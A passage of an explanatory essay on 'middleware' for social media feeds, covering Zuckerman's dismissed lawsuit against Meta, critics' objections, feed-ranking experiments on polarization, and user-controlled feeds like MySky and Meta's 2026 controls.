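Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley never decided these questions. She ruled for Meta in early November 2024 and explained why in a written order on November 22. Zuckerman had a detailed plan in pseudocode, an outline written before the real code, and he expected his engineers to finish the tool within six weeks of a favorable ruling. Corley (2024) found this insufficient, writing in *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* that the dispute "must be about this tool, not a tool". Without code, she couldn't know how the tool would interact with Facebook. Meta had also never contacted Zuckerman about the tool, and she held that its threats against Barclay and others didn't show that it would sue him.

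Zuckerman feared a lawsuit for releasing the tool, and Corley noted that he had given no legal reason why he couldn't write the code before finding out whether the tool was legal. She dismissed the case without prejudice, so he can file it again.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's page for *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* now lists the case as "Concluded". In the article published online in December 2025, Zuckerman and Brickman wrote that the lab was still working on the tool, that Meta had made this quite difficult, and that the court had invited them back once they had working code. Code alone may not be enough, since Corley also objected to the lack of any contact with Meta. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that Zuckerman had released the tool or returned to court.

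Even a complete victory would have left Meta able to obstruct Zuckerman by changing its code, as he and Brickman concede. They describe the case as an attempt to stop Meta from blocking the tool, but Zuckerman had asked only for a ruling on his legal liability. Eric Goldman, a law professor, asked in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds* what the case would accomplish if Facebook could still block the tool or stop people from using it. He also thought Zuckerman had made things harder by attaching a research study, because less careful researchers could use the same argument to collect data. A win would have removed the threat that made Barclay give up, but it wouldn't have given anyone an API, so Zuckerman would still need new legislation for the rest of his program.

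### From feeds to chatbots

Zuckerman has since extended his worry about owners to artificial intelligence. In *Civic Information Architecture*, published in the summer issue of the journal *Daedalus*, Zuckerman (2026) defined platform power as the control that the owner of a social media platform, search engine or AI chatbot has over what people see or share. He thought companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might change people's understanding of the world even more than Google had. As remedies, he discussed "sovereign AI", which countries would build on servers and data they control, and information systems led by citizens. He did not propose middleware for chatbots.

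## Would giving users control fix the problem?

Several critics doubt that social media would get much better even if Congress passed the law that Zuckerman and Brickman want and anyone could attach a filter of their choice to Facebook. Some of them made this argument in the *Journal of Democracy* in July 2021, in response to Fukuyama's essay, and researchers have since run relevant experiments.

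### Would toxic posts keep spreading?

In three separate commentaries, Robert Faris and Joan Donovan, Nathalie Maréchal, and Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan argued that middleware would not stop the flow of hate speech, conspiracy theories and fake news, and might increase it. Faris and Donovan accused Fukuyama of dismissing the threat from people who manipulate political debate online and drive marginalized groups out of it through harassment.

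Fukuyama largely conceded the prediction. According to Hendrix's transcript, he told the October 2021 panel that if middleware made money, somebody would inevitably start a "MAGA" provider that amplified everything Donald Trump said, and that this would reinforce filter bubbles. But he rejected the critics' goal, arguing in his reply in the journal that neither governments nor companies may legitimately suppress lawful speech, so policy should aim at the platforms' power to amplify some voices and silence others. He had been glad to see Twitter and Facebook remove Trump after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, but he was troubled that they had the power to do it.

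This is a good answer to anyone who wants the government to ban toxic speech. It is weaker against people who want the companies to moderate more, because the First Amendment restrains the government and not Facebook. Zuckerman and Brickman point out that in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court said platforms have the right to moderate most content. Fukuyama's objection to private power is therefore a moral one, and a critic can reasonably reply that leaving harassment up does more damage than taking it down. Middleware also only partly helps targets of harassment. They can hide the threats from themselves, but the people making the threats can choose a provider that circulates them.

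Kate Starbird, a researcher at the University of Washington, raised a problem for the light version of middleware, which was the version Fukuyama thought politically feasible. According to Tech Policy Press' *Progress Toward Re-Architecting Social Media to Serve Society*, she argued that algorithms that recommend and amplify posts cause more of the trouble than individual posts that could be labeled. She added that studies suggest labels are ineffective and can provoke reactions that increase polarization. If she is right, a service that only adds labels would leave most of the problem unsolved. It also couldn't restore deleted posts, and Fukuyama had come to think that takedowns could do as much harm as amplification. He cited reports that platforms had suppressed critics of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi.

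### Keller's practical problems

Daphne Keller, a Stanford colleague of Fukuyama's and a former Google lawyer, supports middleware, but her *Making Middleware Work* (2021) lists four problems to solve first: the technology, the revenue, the cost of curation, and the privacy of users' friends. Fukuyama treated most of her points as friendly amendments and admitted that he didn't have all the answers.

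The technical problem looks much easier now. Keller wondered whether small companies could process a platform's posts remotely and keep up with the platform. Willison (2026) described a Bluesky feed that an outside developer, known as spacecowboy, runs from a gaming PC in a living room for $30 a month, including $20 of electricity. The developer estimates that the same machine could serve all of Bluesky's roughly one million daily users if they switched to the algorithm that needs the least computing power.

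But that feed works by finding people who like the same posts as the user and recommending what else they liked, which doesn't require understanding the posts. Keller's curation problem concerns services that do have to understand them, such as fact-checkers. Facebook employs tens of thousands of people to moderate posts in dozens of languages, and no small provider could match that. Keller suggested a shared database, so that if a risqué Brazilian pop song went viral, for example, only one provider would have to pay to translate the lyrics. She also saw a danger that the big platforms' judgments might spread through the database along with the facts.

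The Internet Content Rating Association tried a similar idea in the early 2000s. People would filter the web using lists from groups they trusted, such as a church. But the groups never took part, because rating websites was hard, thankless and unpaid.

Language models have since made it far cheaper to translate a song or explain a piece of slang. They may also bring back Keller's worry in another form, because providers that rent the same model will get many of the same judgments. Cheaper curation reduces the revenue problem but doesn't solve it. Someone can run a feed from home without much income, but a service that employs journalists can't, and Fukuyama's plan to fund it from the platforms' advertising revenue would require Congress to pass a law.

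The privacy problem Keller raised is the hardest. Suppose a user's cousin posts breastfeeding photos for a few friends, and also comments on the user's private post that covid vaccines are a hoax. The user's middleware company can't label the vaccine claim unless it can read what the cousin shares, but then she loses her privacy to a company she never chose. Keller cited data in which the average Facebook user had 328 friends, of whom only about 54 had public posts, so a provider limited to public posts would miss about five friends in six. On Twitter, by contrast, only about 13% of posts were private.

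She considered asking every friend for consent, letting people sue after a leak, and having Facebook police its own competitors, and found them all clumsy. Fukuyama had no solution for Facebook and said only that the problem was smaller on Twitter and Google. That is true, but it means middleware is easiest to defend on networks where almost everything is public. Facebook was one of the three companies whose power he most wanted to reduce.

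### Can users take control at all?

Olivier Sylvain, a law professor at Fordham University, thinks reformers should stop relying on users. In *Middleware and the Illusory Promise of End-User Control* (2024), he calls the campaign for middleware "laudable but mostly speculative and inapposite". The paper appeared in the same journal issue as Zuckerman and Brickman's article. Sylvain thinks the idea that consumers can control their online experiences has already proved false. He wants enforceable limits on how companies design their services and collect data about people.

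Sylvain and Zuckerman debated this on March 27, 2026, at the Knight Institute's *Can Middleware Save Social Media?* (2026), an event in Washington. The Institute had represented Zuckerman against Meta, and Sylvain is one of its fellows. According to *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control* (Tyler, 2026), Sylvain said that middleware doesn't address a structural problem, which is that platforms know a great deal that users don't and use it to shape what users see. Focusing on the user, he said, "doubles down on the problem we have now".

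For example, a user might install a filter that hides gambling videos. Facebook could still record how long she lingers over everything else, compare her with millions of similar people, and redesign the app to win back her attention, and she would know almost nothing about it.

Zuckerman called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" but also "a way of showing that another world is possible", which could help build the case for broader reform. He mentioned the weekly screen-time reports on smartphones as a sign that people might be more deliberate if they had the chance. This is weak evidence, since plenty of people can look at the number and keep scrolling.

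Sylvain is right about the problems middleware leaves untouched. He is less convincing when he says that it distracts reformers from better laws. Congress had repeatedly failed to pass privacy legislation for other reasons, including free speech concerns, and Zuckerman wants regulation as well as middleware. But there is also little evidence so far for Zuckerman's hope that working tools will lead to reform. Block Party was a working tool, and Twitter responded by charging more than it could afford.

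### Does a different ranking change anything?

Middleware would improve politics only if a different ranking changed how people think or feel, and if people chose that ranking and kept using it. Most experiments have tested only the ranking's effects.

Early results were discouraging. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

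In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted particular posts instead. *Science* published the study in 2025. "Affective polarization" means hostility towards the other party. In the summer of 2024, volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted their X feed and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight characteristics, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. If a post had at least four of them, the software could move it. The process delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first opened, far less than Gobo did.

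The researchers ran two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, they moved hostile posts down the feed for half of the 727 participants. In the other, they added hostile posts for half of the 529 participants. After a week, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on a 0-to-100 thermometer than their control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did.

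Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization, which makes two degrees sound large. But the 95% confidence interval for the warming ran from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

The sample also included only Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and saw a fair amount of politics there. The researchers measured the effect only a day after the experiment ended. Still, the colder ratings partly support Fukuyama's critics, because a partisan provider could expose its users to more hostility in much the same way.

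Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a bigger and much longer test. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary feeds or to one of five alternatives:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
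- One replaced political posts with posts that defied stereotypes about the parties.
- One replaced them with posts that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, which is tiny. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

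The polarization result passed the usual 5% test for statistical significance, but the researchers had ten main outcomes, so one could easily pass by chance. Two things support the result: the estimates for all five alternatives were in the same direction, and the size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that Meta's 2020 studies found no effect because they tested different algorithms. The researchers also expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, since the extension didn't work on phones and less polarized people share less polarizing material. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

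Northwestern University (2026) reported on a third experiment, in which William Brady and colleagues built their own feeds on Bluesky and ran them for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Their engagement-based feed amplified outrage and political content. A chronological feed and one designed to diversify posts showed people less contentious material, and people still had a positive experience.

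### Would people choose a better feed and keep it?

In the two extension experiments, the researchers chose the ranking. About 74% of participants in the X study said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any impact on their experience. This helps the experiment, because people who don't know what has changed can't adjust their answers to match. But few people will seek out a benefit they don't notice, which makes middleware harder to sell.

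Users may dislike some beneficial rankings. In the study by Stray and colleagues, adding news cut polarization by 0.044 standard deviations but lowered people's ratings of their experience by 0.068. Given a choice, users might have turned it off. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones cut polarization by 0.042 without significantly lowering those ratings, so it would probably do better in a market for feeds. But it relied on Perspective, so it would need another way to score posts once that tool closes.

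In *Bonsai*, Princeton researchers El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) built a tool that lets users create a Bluesky feed by describing what they want in plain English. A user might ask for research on quantum computing and no outrage. A language model turns the request into a list of sources and preferences, which the user can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against those preferences and removes those that score 0. The user also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count.

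Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Many liked it. One could finally read people's research without their politics, and several were relieved that liking a post no longer changed what they saw next. But they differed in how much work they would do:

- Four put in significant effort and thought it was worth it.
- Five made a few edits and decided that the feed was good enough.
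- Six were disappointed by their first feed, and either stopped using it or made another.

One participant wanted more control without more effort, telling the researchers, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control." The participants were volunteers, all but one of them academics, and each received a $50 gift card for completing two interviews. Six of them were unhappy with their first feed, and casual users would probably have less patience. The study is far too small to estimate how many people would keep using a feed like this for a year.

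Bonsai also couldn't have run on Facebook. Schwarz (2026) explains in *What happens when social media users take back control?* that it needs a network such as Bluesky or Mastodon, which gives outside developers access to its data.

### Who holds the controls in late 2026?

Since May 2023, Bluesky has let outside developers create feeds that users can install, according to its *Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds* (2023). One of these feeds, MySky, comes close to what Zuckerman and Fukuyama both had in mind. Jonathan Stray, who led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and Renée DiResta of Georgetown University introduced it in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026).

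A MySky user can use sliders to set how much of the feed comes from people they follow, posts those people liked, subjects they have shown interest in, and popular posts. Raising one share lowers the others. Other sliders control how much the ranking favors posts likely to get a reaction and how much it favors constructive ones. On Facebook, someone at the company sets weights like these.

In September 2026, MySky had more than 60,000 daily users. If Bluesky still had about a million, roughly 6% of them used MySky, an impressive share for a tool of this kind. But Bluesky attracts people who care about controlling their feeds, and the 60,000 may include people who never moved a slider. Users choose from options that MySky's developers wrote. The developers also decide what counts as "constructive", and Bluesky still controls the network the feed depends on.

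Meta has moved in the same direction while keeping control of the ranking. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, reports that on October 13, 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Recommendations can change within the same session. But Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals, so someone who asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches one can't be sure which will count for more. Meta also writes the options and can override the user's choice or withdraw the feature.

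El Malki and colleagues warned that controls built by platforms could become "user agency theatre" that companies point to but most people never use. It is too early to say whether Facebook's controls have. Either way, they wouldn't ease Fukuyama's worry about who owns the feed.

A law can at least stop a platform from removing an option. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The platform designs that version, and the user decides whether to switch to it.

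Australia wants to require platforms to build a switch that turns off algorithmic recommendations. Users could turn the platform's recommendations off but could not choose someone else's. Trattner considers an on-off switch insufficient, and much would depend on what replaced the recommendations. DiResta and Kramer point out that a chronological feed would give the most prominence to whoever posted most often.
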